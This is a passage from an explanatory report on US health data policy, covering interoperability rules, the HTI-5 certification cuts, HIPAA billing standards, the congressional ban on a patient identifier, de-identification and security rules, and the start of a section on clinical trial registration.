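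This repair did not require anyone to replace their record system, because a vendor could add a FHIR interface to its existing product, much as hospitals could add FHIR beside their version 2 messages. The difficulty of switching systems, which protected the vendors, therefore did not keep their interfaces closed.

Information blocking has been harder to police because there can be good reasons for refusing to share data. ONC therefore wrote exceptions for activities described in a later rule as "reasonable and necessary" (Federal Register, 2024), such as withholding data to prevent harm to a patient. An app developer who is told that a connection is infeasible cannot easily check whether that is true. *Fewer health information exchanges say they experience info blocking* (Olsen, 2026) reports ONC's finding that fewer companies may now be impeding data sharing, though some may do so often.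 The finding is based on the impressions of organisations that want the data, and they may mistake some lawful refusals for blocking.

### The 2026 cut to certification

In December 2025 the health department (HHS) proposed a rule to shrink the certification programme that had grown out of HITECH. The rule is known as HTI-5, after its series title, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*. HHS (2025) said the rule would remove more than half of the certification criteria and revise or remove some information-blocking exceptions that companies might abuse. The blogger healthapiguy, in a post also titled *HTI-5*, counted 34 of the 60 criteria for removal and another seven for revision.

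The final rule, released on 26 October 2026, went less far. *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that ONC removed 14 criteria and revised seven. ONC left the other 39 unchanged and postponed its decisions on information blocking. Most of the changes take effect on 28 December 2026, according to GAO's review for Congress, *Department of Health and Human Services*.

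In *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), ONC describes the rule in more sweeping terms than that count suggests, saying that American data exchange has "bent decisively" toward FHIR and promising to remove older criteria "aggressively". But Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reported that ONC had kept the older document format, a version of CDA, as the required way to send summaries when patients move between providers for several more years. Hospitals rely on those documents every day, and ONC conceded that FHIR still needs work for some uses.

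ONC did drop a much newer requirement, introduced by a January 2024 rule, that vendors show clinicians where a prediction tool's data came from and how its makers had tested it. Few hospitals could have come to depend on the requirement in so short a time.

The department expected savings of $1.53 billion when it proposed removing 34 criteria, and $1.55 billion when it reduced the number to 14. The two estimates may use different methods. If they use the same method, the 20 criteria it kept were costing vendors almost nothing, which weakens the case for proposing to remove them.

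Vendors benefited from the changes. The EHR Association (2026), which represents them, welcomed the lighter certification rules and thanked ONC for taking its concerns about the information-blocking proposals seriously. Pierson would have expected this, since the companies that grew under the early rules had the means and motive to shape the later ones. The changes may also hurt the largest vendors, because ONC expects cheaper certification to attract new competitors.

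### Fax machines beside national networks

The American Hospital Association surveys hospitals every year or two about how they exchange patient records with outside organisations. Patel and colleagues compared the 2018 and 2025 answers, and the table shows the share of hospitals that used each method.

| Method | Sent, 2018 | Sent, 2025 | Received, 2018 | Received, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mail or fax | 71% | 73% | 76% | 80% |
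| Secure direct messages | 61% | 76% | 49% | 61% |
| Local or regional exchange | 59% | 78% | 46% | 73% |
| A record vendor's own network | 43% | 62% | 41% | 67% |
| National networks | 35% | 75% | 32% | 74% |

The use of national networks more than doubled in seven years, but hospitals kept faxing. The figures count hospitals, not records, so a hospital that faxes one summary a week counts the same as one that faxes hundreds, and the volume of faxes may have fallen substantially. But a hospital cannot stop faxing while any of its partners has no other way to receive records, and the 2025 answers suggest that most hospitals still have such partners.

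Some of those partners, including nursing homes and most psychiatric facilities, could not claim HITECH payments. In the 2025 survey, hospitals were much more likely to exchange usable data with most other hospitals than with most behavioural health facilities.

ONC's *Electronic Health Information Exchange by Hospitals* (2026) tracks whether hospitals send records, receive them, search for them, and integrate them into their own systems. The share of hospitals doing all four rose from 23 percent in 2014 to 76 percent in 2025. Integration has stayed at 78 or 79 percent since 2022, while the other three have risen above 90 percent. Integration probably lags because it needs agreed codes, while a doctor can read a document without them.

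The survey also asked about seven obstacles, including custom-built interfaces, matching records to the right patient, and exchanging data with another vendor's system. Most hospitals can now connect, though many still have some difficulty. Between 2023 and 2025, the share of hospitals that called an obstacle major fell for all seven, but the share reporting at least a minor difficulty rose for five.

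### Would exchange rules have worked better first?

Defenders of HITECH argue that few hospitals had electronic records to connect in 2009. If 16 percent of hospitals have electronic records, the chance that two picked at random both have them is under 3 percent. At 76 percent adoption, it is about 58 percent. A rule requiring exchange in 2010 would have made most hospitals send records to places that could not read them. Adler-Milstein herself predicted in 2017 that the money might not feel well spent at the time but would "a decade from now" (Medical Xpress, *Program that paid hospitals to adopt electronic records delivers dramatic results*).

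This is a good defence of paying for adoption, but a weaker defence of the payment terms. The government could have certified only products that sent data in a single shared format, or held back part of each payment until a hospital was exchanging records with a neighbour that also had an electronic system. It had the most leverage while hospitals still wanted the money. After that it had to rely on penalties, which it could not enforce even against software companies until 2023.

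However, a strict exchange rule in 2009 would have had to specify a format, and FHIR did not exist until 2011. The likely candidates were HL7 version 2, which had local variations, and version 3, which few American programmers could use. England's national programme had committed to version 3, which HL7 later moved on from. By regulating exchange late, the United States unintentionally ended up requiring a better format.

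Denmark started with data exchange. In 1994 its health authorities set up MedCom, a joint project to write common message formats for prescriptions, laboratory results, referrals and discharge letters. Nearly all Danish family doctors were using them by the mid-2000s, when few American doctors had electronic records of any kind. Denmark has about six million people and a tax-funded health service, so a few public bodies could agree on the rules and expect everyone to follow them, which no American agency was in a position to do in 2009.

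Denmark's shared message standards did not lead to common records. Its hospitals bought different systems, and a national model for hospital records failed in the 2000s. MedCom had also chosen EDIFACT, a 1980s text format that, like HL7 version 2, identifies data by position. Three decades later, MedCom is still moving those messages to FHIR.

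## Why do HIPAA's billing standards change so slowly, and why is there no patient identifier?

American insurers and doctors got shared national formats early for one kind of message, the bill. In the mid-1990s insurers took electronic claims in roughly 400 formats, so a doctor's office needed software or a middleman that could produce the right one for each insurer. The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) required HHS to replace them with one national set. The Act is best known for the privacy and security rules that HHS made under it, but its billing provisions were meant to cut the cost of paperwork.

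Congress ordered HHS to adopt standard formats for nine electronic transactions, including claims, payments, eligibility checks and prior authorisation (an insurer's approval before treatment). HHS also had to choose the codes for diagnoses, procedures and drugs used in those formats, and to adopt what the U.S. Code calls a "standard unique health identifier" for every individual, employer, health plan and provider.

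These standards bind *covered entities*: health plans, clearinghouses (companies that translate and forward claims), and providers that send any of the transactions electronically. HHS had 18 months to adopt most of the standards. Thirty years later, it has replaced the claim format once, has only just adopted a format for the documents that support a claim, and has never adopted a patient identifier.

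### How a claim format changes

The formats come from X12, a standards organisation whose members include insurers, software companies and government agencies. HHS's *Administrative Simplification; Adoption of Standards for Health Care Claims Attachments Transactions* (2026) describes how an X12 text becomes a legal requirement. X12's members draft a version, take public comments and vote on it. X12 must also consult four bodies that represent hospital billers, other claimants, dentists and the industry as a whole. It then takes the version to the National Committee on Vital and Health Statistics (NCVHS), a panel of outside advisers, which holds hearings and writes to the health secretary. If HHS agrees, it publishes a proposed rule with an estimate of costs and savings, considers the comments and issues a final rule. Covered entities get 24 months to comply with a new standard and at least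 180 days to comply with a change to an existing one.

The Act lets HHS modify a standard as often as once every 12 months, but moving from version 4010 of the billing formats to version 5010 took more than a decade. HHS made 4010 the first mandatory format in August 2000, and Congress let anyone who asked for more time wait until October 2003 to use it. X12 voted on 5010 in 2003 (Banks 2023, *NCVHS Update*), but HHS didn't propose it until August 2008, with a compliance date of April 2010. After the industry objected, HHS adopted 5010 in January 2009 and moved the compliance date to January 2012. *Adopted Standards and Operating Rules*, a page from CMS, the HHS agency that runs Medicare and oversees these formats, still lists 5010 as the standard for every transaction outside retail pharmacy.

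In June 2022, X12 asked for version 8020 of the claim and payment formats to replace version 5010. NCVHS (2023) accepted that 5010 was obsolete but advised HHS not to adopt 8020. The other transactions would have stayed on 5010, and nobody had shown that the two versions would work together. Version 8020 also had no room for two expected code changes, a longer drug code and the eleventh revision of the International Classification of Diseases.

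The committee's remaining objection was that it had too little evidence on costs and benefits. No organisation had added to the data X12 supplied, and some said they would have no figures until HHS published a proposed rule. This is circular, because HHS waits for the committee's recommendation before it proposes a rule.

To answer the mixed-version objection, X12 (2025) recommended moving every mandated transaction to version 8060, which it had published that September. It sent the letter to NCVHS, which had not met for months. NCVHS's *Roster* (2026) lists terms beginning on 30 December 2025, eight days after the date of the letter. The new members first met in April 2026 and discussed a privacy rule that HHS had proposed in 2021, according to WEDI's *NCVHS Deliberates on Modifications to HIPAA Privacy Proposed Rule* (2026).

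CMS meanwhile collected opinions through WEDI, the industry workgroup that HIPAA names as an adviser, and held a listening session on 1 July 2026. One question was whether software vendors could be ready in about three years. If they were, and the rule kept to that schedule, 5010 would have been mandatory for seventeen and a half years when it was replaced. CMS's *Events and Latest News*, updated on 5 November 2026, lists the session but no proposed rule.

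### Why everyone has to move together

Suppose a patient has two insurers. The first has moved to version 8060 and tells the hospital in detail why it paid only part of the bill. The hospital must pass that explanation to the second insurer, which still uses 5010, and some of the details have no place in the older format. Tennant (2026), in *CMS Listening Session*, reported that WEDI's members worried about several such mismatches between versions, including a 5010 claim answered with an 8060 payment notice.

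The chance that everyone is ready on the same day falls quickly as the number of partners grows. If each insurer independently had a 90 percent chance of being ready, a clinic that bills 20 insurers would have only a 12 percent chance of finding them all ready (0.9^20). Most clinics also depend on a software vendor, and the deadline does not bind vendors because they are not covered entities, even though they have to do much of the work.

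Clearinghouses can ease the change by converting one version into the other, as many did for 5010. But conversion cannot supply information the sender never recorded. It can also prolong the transition, because an insurer whose clearinghouse translates everything has less reason to upgrade.

Another option is to stop requiring a single version. In 2022 NCVHS recommended letting covered entities support more than one version at a time. In response, the hospital billing committee, NUBC (2022), asked whether one organisation could send its claims in 5010 and its eligibility checks in 8020. Allowing this would reduce the uniformity that HIPAA was meant to create.

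WEDI's *Federal Policy Consultation Report* (2026) shows divided opinion on 8060. The American Hospital Association supports modernisation but wants a plain explanation of what hospitals would gain. The American Medical Association thinks adoption is premature because small practices have little capacity for the work. The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association had not finished weighing costs against benefits. Availity, a clearinghouse that can expect business from the change, strongly supports it.

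Only about 17 of the 120 respondents to WEDI's survey were providers, and most of those were large health systems. The survey is therefore weak evidence about small practices, which expect the most trouble. Still, respondents made specific complaints about 5010, including missing data that they make up for with phone calls, faxes and insurers' websites. Dentists said that 5010 does not support some of their ordinary work, such as asking an insurer in advance what it will pay.

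It is unclear how much harm the long use of 5010 has done. One written statement to WEDI argued that the version meets most needs and that only the eligibility and claim-status formats are worth upgrading. According to Banks's slides, 97 percent of medical claims were sent electronically in 2022, so the format does its main job. That wide use also makes it hard to replace, since a change would affect nearly every payment in American medicine.

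### Supporting documents

Sometimes a claim form doesn't contain enough information for an insurer to decide whether to pay. If a surgeon performs an operation that has no billing code, for instance, the insurer will want to read the surgeon's notes. In HIPAA, Congress ordered a standard for sending such documents, called *attachments*, and set a deadline of early 1999.

HHS proposed a standard for claims attachments in 2005, limited to a few services such as ambulances and laboratory tests. It dropped the plan after commenters persuaded it that the technology was immature and users were not ready. In 2010 Congress again ordered HHS to adopt a standard, this time by January 2014. The advisory committee told HHS in 2012 that a recommendation would be premature, and in 2016 that the standards were ready. HHS proposed a second rule in December 2022 and made it final in March 2026.

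| Step | Version 5010 | Attachments | Version 8060 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | X12 votes, 2003 | HIPAA, August 1996 | X12 publishes, September 2025 |
| HHS proposes a rule | August 2008, after about 5 years | September 2005, after 9 years; December 2022, after 17 more | Not by early November 2026 |
| HHS issues the final rule | January 2009, after 5 months | March 2026, after 3 years | |
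| Compliance is due | January 2012, after 3 years | May 2028, after 2 years | |

In both completed cases, the longest wait came before HHS made the proposal it eventually adopted. The legal procedure of proposal, comment and final rule took five months for 5010 and just over three years for attachments. Shortening that procedure would therefore remove only a small part of the delay.

The attachments rule requires version 6020 of two X12 messages, one that an insurer uses to ask for a document and one that the provider uses to send it. The claims themselves will still use version 5010. HHS gave several reasons for choosing 6020. Unlike 5010, it has a segment that can carry encoded clinical files. It also has fields for the insurer's own claim number, which matches the document to the right claim, and for a LOINC code (from a list laboratories also use), which identifies the type of document.

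Some commenters wanted 8020 instead, and one group accused HHS of "2016-based thinking". HHS answered that it could lawfully adopt only versions that had been through the full process, and NCVHS had not recommended anything newer than 6020, which was already old in 2022. WEDI's members have since asked to go straight to 8060 so that they don't have to install 6020 and then replace it soon afterwards.

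The document inside the message will be in HL7's CDA format, described above. Commenters pointed out that HL7 planned to stop updating CDA and concentrate on FHIR. HHS replied that HL7 must maintain any guide that HHS has adopted under HIPAA. A legal mandate can therefore keep a format in use after its developer wants to move on to another.

HHS estimates that the rule will save $782 million a year and cost $478 million, a net gain of about $304 million. The estimate assumes electronic records, which few hospitals had until the 2010s, so it can't be applied to every year of delay since 1999.

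HHS had also proposed X12 attachments for prior authorisation but left them out of the final rule. Few organisations had used X12's prior authorisation format, and in January 2024 CMS had required many insurers to offer a FHIR connection for the same purpose. HHS has since proposed replacing the X12 format with FHIR. In the meantime, CMS has said it will not penalise covered entities that use FHIR instead. Tennant found no strong demand to replace any of the other X12 transactions. The prior authorisation format was the easiest to abandon because it had the smallest installed base, and regulators could begin by not enforcing it.

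### Four identifiers from one sentence

The order for identifiers offers a rough natural experiment, because one sentence of one statute gave the same department the same task four times.

| Identifier | What HHS did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | Adopted the existing federal tax number in 2002 | In general use since 2004 |
| Provider | Created a new ten-digit number in 2004 | In general use since 2007 |
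| Health plan | Created a new number in 2012 and suspended it in 2014 | HHS rescinded it in 2019 |
| Individual patient | Published a paper on the options in 1998 | Congress has blocked it since October 1998 |

The employer identifier cost almost nothing because employers already had a tax number. Doctors often had a different number for each insurer, so a single number saved them work. Medicare could also refuse to pay claims that lacked it.

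The health plan number offered no such gain. Insurers and clearinghouses already routed claims with their own payer codes, and a new number would have disrupted a system that worked. HHS withdrew it in 2019, according to HIPAA Journal. The existing codes prevailed even though Congress had ordered HHS to adopt a standard number.

The comparison is imperfect because the patient number differs from the other identifiers in more than its politics. It would cover some 340 million people and be attached to far more sensitive information. Still, the comparison shows that an order from Congress was not enough to produce a standard.

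The early rule on provider numbers also let hospitals decide whether their departments needed separate numbers, so one hospital may use a single number for everything while another has dozens. As hospitals bought outlying clinics, insurers lost track of where treatment took place, which matters because hospital departments often charge more than doctors' offices. Georgetown CHIR's *Unique National Provider Identifiers And A Push For Transparency* explains that a 2026 law requires a separate number for each off-campus outpatient department that bills Medicare, from January 2028. Getting a number may take five minutes, and people interviewed about a similar Colorado law could not recall hospitals complaining. This repair was easy because hospitals could add numbers without replacing the system. However, the federal law covers only Medicare, so hospitals may still use a single number with private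 insurers.

### A ban that Congress renews every year

In July 1998 HHS published a paper on possible patient numbers, and newspapers reported that the government was planning a medical identity code for every American. Vice President Al Gore soon announced that the administration would not adopt one until privacy protections were in place. In October Congress went further by adding a rider to the law that funded HHS. The rider forbids HHS to spend its funds on adopting any final standard for a patient identifier "until legislation is enacted specifically approving the standard", except for identifiers assigned to people as employers or health care providers.

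The rider expires with each spending law that contains it, but Congress has renewed it every year, even after the privacy rules that Gore was waiting for came into force for most organisations in 2003.

The House of Representatives then tried to remove the rider. In June 2019 it voted 246 to 178 to drop the rider from the fiscal year 2020 bill, and a year later it did the same by voice vote. The House bill and a Senate draft for 2022 also left the rider out, as did the House committee's bill for 2023, which never reached the floor. But the final law included the rider each time, and Congress renewed it again for 2026. In April 2026 a coalition called Patient ID Now asked both chambers to leave it out for 2027, according to AMIA (2026), a professional association for medical computing.

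The rider expires unless Congress renews it, but negotiators on a spending bill usually start from the previous year's text, which already includes it. Removing it requires the agreement of both chambers and, in practice, 60 of the 100 senators. Because negotiators need a deal to keep the government open, one side can keep the rider if it cares enough to insist. When Congress misses its deadline and passes a stopgap bill, the previous year's conditions normally carry over too.

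Opponents of the identifier have also been unable to remove the requirement from HIPAA. Senator Rand Paul has introduced bills to do so, but they have not passed. So HIPAA still requires HHS to adopt a patient identifier, and the spending law still forbids it to do so.

### The privacy case for the ban

Supporters of the ban argue that a single number would make it easier to assemble someone's whole medical history without their knowledge. If a pharmacy, a clinic and an insurer all used the same number, anyone with leaked records from all three could quickly combine them, which is hard when each uses its own.

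The best evidence for opponents of a patient identifier is the Social Security number. The government created it in 1936 to track workers' earnings, and banks, universities and tax authorities later adopted it. Medicare printed a number based on it on members' cards until 2018, when CMS began replacing the cards to reduce the risk of identity theft. Rules that limit a number to one use may not last once many organisations find it convenient.

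Denmark has the kind of patient identifier that American campaigners want, and its experience supports both sides of the debate. Danish hospitals and doctors have used the national personal number for decades, which makes it easy to tell patients apart. In 2015, however, a Danish health institute mailed two unencrypted discs holding health data and personal numbers for more than five million people, and the postal service delivered them to a Chinese visa office by mistake.

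Despite the ban, hospitals, insurers and data companies link Americans' records by name, birth date, address and sometimes Social Security number. Criminals who stole the records of about 190 million Americans from the clearinghouse Change Healthcare in 2024 could identify the victims without a national patient number. A new number might make such a theft more harmful, but nobody has measured by how much.

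### The safety case against it

Without a shared patient number, a hospital's computer compares details such as name, sex, birth date and address, and gives each pair of records a score. If the score is above some threshold, it treats both records as belonging to one person. A low threshold merges different people's records, so a doctor may see another patient's allergies or blood type, while a high threshold leaves one person with several incomplete records. Better software can reduce both errors, but with a given set of details, moving the threshold reduces one error and increases the other.

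The best-known example comes from Harris County's public hospitals in Houston. Their database once held 2,488 patients named Maria Garcia, 231 of whom shared a birth date with another Maria Garcia. If 2,488 people's birth dates were spread evenly across 70 years, about 230 of them would share one by chance alone. More careful typing cannot distinguish two women with the same name and birth date. An address or phone number might, and a unique number would. If that number included a check digit, as the provider number does, a computer could also catch any single mistyped digit.

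Matching errors become more common when records cross organisations. Kaiser Permanente, a large hospital and insurance group, told federal officials for a 2014 report that it matched over 90 percent of records within a region but only 50 to 60 percent of those it exchanged between regions or with outside partners. These figures come from one organisation and are twelve years old, so today's rates may be considerably better.

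Evidence of injury is harder to interpret. ECRI, a patient safety organisation, examined more than 7,600 wrong-patient events that 181 organisations reported between 2013 and 2015, and about 9 percent of them led to harm or death. Many such events happen when a nurse skips a wristband check or a doctor opens the wrong chart, and a national number would do little to prevent those. Reporting was also voluntary, so the data cannot show how common the errors are.

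The financial estimates are more doubtful. Campaigners say denied claims caused by patient misidentification cost the average hospital $2.5 million a year and the whole system $6.7 billion. The country has about 6,000 hospitals, so the first figure implies a total of about $15 billion, and at least one of the two figures must be wrong.

A patient number might also work less well than its supporters hope. Beth Haenke Just and colleagues studied almost 400,000 pairs of duplicate hospital records in 2016 and found that the Social Security numbers did not match in more than half of them, often because one was missing. Patients would forget or mistype a new number too, and hospitals would still have to match by name for emergencies, visitors and old records. RAND, a research institute, estimated in 2008 that a patient identifier would cost up to $11 billion to introduce and would probably repay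 that cost, though technology companies funded the study.

If Congress let the rider lapse, HHS would still have to take a patient identifier through the same hearings, proposed rule and compliance period as a billing format. The employer number took eight years from the passage of HIPAA to reach general use, and the provider number took almost eleven.

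## How did HIPAA's first definitions set the limits of health privacy law?

The part of HIPAA that required standard billing formats also determined who would have to follow American health privacy law. Congress had not agreed on privacy rules in 1996, so it gave itself until August 1999 to pass them and told HHS to write its own if Congress missed that deadline. The Congressional Research Service's *The HIPAA Privacy Rule* describes privacy as to some extent a "second-order policy priority" within a wider reform of health care.

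Congress missed the deadline, so HHS published the Privacy Rule in December 2000. It revised the rule in 2002, and most organisations had to comply from April 2003. HHS could apply the rule only to the covered entities that the Act had named for billing purposes. A therapist who takes cash and never bills electronically is therefore not covered, while one who sends electronic claims must protect every patient's record, including paper notes and the records of patients who pay cash.

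HHS knew this left gaps. In 1997 the health secretary, Donna Shalala, had asked Congress for a law that also bound organisations receiving records from doctors and insurers. A 1995 European directive already gave health data special protection regardless of who held it. The narrower American approach was still reasonable at the time, since doctors, hospitals and insurers held nearly all medical records.

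### One heart rate, three holders

Suppose a clinic that bills electronically measures a patient's heart rate at 110 beats a minute. HIPAA protects the reading. The clinic can use it for treatment and billing, but it needs the patient's written permission to sell it or pass it to an advertiser. The patient can demand a copy, and HHS can fine the clinic for careless handling.

An hour later the patient's watch records the same 110 beats and sends the figure to its maker's app. The maker is not a health plan, a clearinghouse or a provider that bills electronically, so HIPAA does not apply. The maker's privacy policy, consumer protection law and the law of the patient's state govern what happens to the reading.

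If the patient pastes the clinic's reading into a general chatbot to ask what it means, HIPAA still protects the clinic's copy but usually not the chatbot company's. But if the clinic hires the same company to handle its records, the company becomes a *business associate*, a firm that handles patients' data on behalf of a covered entity, and HIPAA applies to what it holds in that role.

### Removing a patient's identity

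The Privacy Rule does not restrict data that identify nobody, so hospitals can share or sell them. One way to meet this standard is the "safe harbor", which requires the hospital to remove 18 kinds of identifier and to know of no way to identify someone from the rest.

| Type | What the hospital removes |
|---|---|
| Body | Names; full-face photographs; fingerprints, voiceprints and other biometric identifiers |
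| Place and time | Areas smaller than a state; dates more exact than a year, and ages over 89 |
| Contact | Telephone numbers; fax numbers; email addresses |
| Issued numbers | Social Security, medical record, health plan, account, and certificate or licence numbers |
| Property and internet use | Vehicle identifiers; device identifiers; web addresses; internet protocol (IP) addresses |
| Anything else | Any other unique number, characteristic or code |

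Under an exception to the rule on places, the hospital may keep the first three digits of a ZIP code if the ZIP codes that start with those digits have a combined population of more than 20,000. Otherwise it must replace the three digits with 000. HHS guidance based on the 2000 census listed 17 three-digit prefixes that did not meet this threshold.

Suppose Jane Doe, the invented patient in the HL7 message above, lives in ZIP code 02139 in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The hospital deletes her name and patient number, shortens her ZIP code to 021, and keeps only the years of her birth (1962) and admission (2026). It leaves her sex and height unchanged.

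Alternatively, an expert with statistical training can determine and document that there is only a "very small" risk of the expected recipient identifying a patient, even with other reasonably available information. HHS never put a number on "very small". This method can let a hospital keep exact admission dates, which the safe harbor forbids, but the hospital has to pay for the analysis and may have to defend it.

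### How often the list fails

In 1997 the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney showed why dates and postcodes matter by comparing supposedly anonymous data with a voter list to identify the hospital record of William Weld, the governor of Massachusetts. She later estimated that full birth date, sex and five-digit postcode could single out 87 percent of Americans, compared with 0.04 percent for year of birth, sex and three digits of the postcode.

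A test commissioned by ONC, the federal health computing agency, had a similar result. Researchers tried to identify people in 15,000 records that met the safe harbor standard by matching the records against commercial data, and correctly identified two.

Both results apply to an attacker who has little beyond basic demographic details. In 2017 Sweeney and colleagues tried to identify participants in an environmental health study whose records also described their homes, which public property records could help to match. They correctly named 8 of 32 people. The sample was tiny, but the rate was nearly 2,000 times that in the ONC test.

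Records from wearable devices may be even harder to disguise. In 2018 Liangyuan Na and colleagues took activity data from a national survey of 4,720 adults, split each person's record in two, and used software to match the halves with the help of some demographic details. The software matched the records of about 95 percent of the adults. A real attacker would need a second record with a name attached, which the maker of a fitness app might have. It is unclear whether an activity record counts as a "unique characteristic" under the last item on the list. The list's 18 categories, which HHS has not changed since 2002, include fax numbers but do not mention genetic sequences.

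Researchers still build datasets around the list because it lets them know in advance what is lawful. A programmer can apply it without a statistician, and hospital lawyers and ethics boards already know it. MIMIC, a widely used database of intensive care patients in Boston, moves each patient's dates by a random amount into the years between 2100 and 2200. A five-day stay still lasts five days, but researchers cannot use the shifted dates to study a particular heatwave. The third version of the database also gave patients over 89 an age of about 300, which many people did not expect when they calculated average ages.

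### Safeguards a clinic could decline

HHS published a separate Security Rule for electronic records in February 2003. It required some safeguards, such as a risk analysis, and called others "addressable". An organisation had to consider whether an addressable safeguard was reasonable in its circumstances. If it decided the safeguard was not reasonable, it had to write down why and adopt an equivalent measure where that was reasonable.

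The HIPAA Security Rule made encryption "addressable" rather than required, which let each organisation assess whether it was reasonable and document the decision. This flexibility let one rule cover both solo doctors and hospital chains, but it also let a clinic conclude in 2005 that encryption was too expensive and never revisit the decision as the price fell. The rule called for periodic reviews, though HHS rarely checked. In 2009 Congress left encryption addressable but gave organisations an incentive to use it, by excusing them from reporting a breach if the lost records were encrypted.

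The last major update, in January 2013, extended the Security Rule to business associates. In January 2025 HHS proposed another, which would end the addressable category with a few exceptions. Fierce Healthcare's *Feds push back HIPAA security rule overhaul to July 2027* lists the proposal's main requirements, including encryption, annual tests in which hired experts try to break in, and *multifactor authentication*, which adds a second proof of identity to a password.

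The case for the proposal relies heavily on the 2024 theft of records from Change Healthcare. The criminals used a stolen password to log in to a remote-access portal that had no multifactor authentication. Change's owner, UnitedHealth, told Congress that its own policy already required multifactor authentication, so a legal requirement might not have prevented the lapse. But it would have made the lapse a clear violation and given the company a stronger reason to look for it.

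HHS received nearly 5,000 comments on the proposal. In December 2025 the College of Healthcare Information Management Executives (CHIME), which represents hospital technology chiefs, and more than 100 health systems and other organisations asked HHS to withdraw it. They objected to the cost and to timetables they considered unreasonable. They also said the proposal conflicted with the administration's deregulation policy, as Troutman Pepper Locke's *HIPAA Rulemaking Delays* (2026) notes. The complaint about cost has some basis, since HHS itself estimated about $9 billion for the first year. Hospitals also point out that most stolen records come from vendors and other outside companies. That supports strict rules on vendors, which the proposal contains, more than it supports leaving hospitals alone.

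HHS had planned to finish the rule in May 2026, but it moved the date to July 2027 and reclassified the work as a "long-term action". Alston & Bird's *HHS Office for Civil Rights Delays Final HIPAA Security Rule Until 2027* (2026) reported that some in the industry still hoped HHS would quietly drop the proposal, but judged that some version was still likely. Another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine, expected only the less controversial parts to survive. Even if HHS keeps to July 2027, the addressable category will have lasted more than 24 years.

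### The privacy changes that did arrive

On 16 November 2026, HHS announced the final version of the Privacy Rule changes it had proposed in January 2021. They take effect on 19 January 2027, according to GAO, and covered entities then have 180 days to comply, until mid-July. Alder (2026), in *HIPAA Privacy Rule Update*, counted 5 years, 11 months and 6 days from the proposal's announcement in December 2020 to the final rule. The first Trump administration proposed the changes near the end of its term, the Biden administration did not advance them, and the second Trump administration took them up again.

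The main change for patients is a faster response to requests for their records. Pennic (2026), in *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule*, reports that covered entities must answer within 15 calendar days instead of 30, with one extension of up to 30 days. They must also send electronic records to a patient's chosen app when they can produce the records in the right format.

The rule defines a "personal health application" as one that covered entities and their business associates do not manage. The new right therefore helps patients move records to companies that HIPAA does not bind. Health Data Management's *New HIPAA rule strengthens patients’ access through personal health apps* (2026) explains that the rule separates these apps from products acting for a health organisation, even where one company offers both. HHS has now written the distinction between the watch and the clinic, from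 the example above, into the rule.

HHS can move faster when politicians want it to, but courts can still strike down its changes. It finished a 2024 amendment on the privacy of reproductive health care in about a year. HHS's *HIPAA Privacy Rule Final Rule to Support Reproductive Health Care Privacy* records that a federal court in Texas struck down most of the amendment on 18 June 2025. The court held that HHS had exceeded the powers Congress gave it in HIPAA. The 1996 text therefore limits what HHS can do for patients as well as whom it can regulate.

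### Laws built around the gap

Congress and the states have added protections without changing HIPAA's list of covered entities. At first HHS could regulate a hospital's vendors only through the contracts it required hospitals to sign with them. The HITECH Act of 2009 made these vendors, called business associates, directly answerable to HHS, although the rule implementing this did not come out until January 2013. The change applied to thousands of companies, but only those working for a covered entity.

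The same Act ordered the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, to write a breach rule for companies that work for the patient. Makers of personal health records outside HIPAA must tell customers and the FTC when they lose identifiable data. The FTC's *On Breaches by Health Apps and Other Connected Devices* (2021) acknowledged that the agency had never enforced the rule. It also interpreted the rule broadly, counting the sharing of data without the user's permission as a breach and covering any app that could draw information from several sources, such as the user and a fitness tracker.

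The first case came in 2023, against GoodRx, a drug discount service that had passed users' health information to advertisers. The FTC put its broad reading into a formal rule in 2024, and its *Rescission of Policy Statement* later withdrew the 2021 document as superseded. The breach rule is much narrower than HIPAA. It does not give people a right to see their data, and it does not stop a company from using data in ways the customer has agreed to.

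Washington State went further in 2023 with its My Health My Data Act. Companies need consent to collect more health data than their service requires and a signed authorisation to sell health data, and residents can sue. The Act covers health information inferred from other data, so lawyers have had to ask whether shopping records count. HIPAA's definition avoids that problem because an organisation can usually tell whether it sends electronic claims.

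Washington's My Health My Data Act exempts information that HIPAA already protects, and the FTC's Health Breach Notification Rule exempts entities that HIPAA covers, so both apply to what HIPAA leaves out. If Congress extended HIPAA to app makers, those exemptions would probably widen too. Washington residents could then lose their right to sue over data those apps hold, because HIPAA gives patients no such right. That risk gives privacy campaigners who think HIPAA covers too little a reason to oppose expanding it.

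These later laws cannot be why the definition originally survived, since Congress had already left it alone for more than a decade before the first of them. HHS cannot change a statute, and Congress has never agreed on a general privacy law. But the newer laws reduce the pressure to act and give more people a stake in the present boundary. A bill that Senator Bill Cassidy introduced in November 2025 would protect data collected by apps and wearable devices through new rules modelled on HIPAA, again leaving the definition of a covered entity unchanged.

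## What did the first rules on registering clinical trials settle?

In 1997, a year after HIPAA, Congress ordered the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American medical research, to build a public list of clinical trials. The list was meant to help seriously ill patients find experimental treatments. Some researchers had wanted one since the 1980s because trials with disappointing results often went unpublished.

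*Registration of randomized controlled trials in nursing journals* cites estimates that up to half of all trials are never published. Authors are keener to write up successful trials, and editors are keener to publish them. Suppose four of ten trials of a drug find a benefit and six find none. If journals publish all four successes and two of the failures, a doctor who reads every published trial will think the drug worked in four trials out of six.

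A published trial can mislead in a similar way, because most trials measure many things, such as deaths, heart attacks and days in hospital. Under the usual statistical test, a useless drug has a 2.5 percent chance of appearing beneficial on any one measure. With ten unrelated measures, it has about a 22 percent chance of appearing beneficial on at least one (1 − 0.975^10). Researchers who choose their main measure after seeing the data can pick one on which the drug appears to work.

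Registration before enrolment addresses both problems. Before the first patient joins, researchers enter the trial in a public registry, listing its treatment, planned size and *primary outcome*, the measure by which they will judge the treatment. Because nobody knows the results yet, the registry includes trials that will fail as well as those that will succeed. Anyone can later look for registered trials that produced no paper, or compare the outcome in a paper with the one in the registry. Late registration gives much weaker protection, because researchers who have seen the data can choose a primary outcome to match.

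### From patients' directory to legal duty

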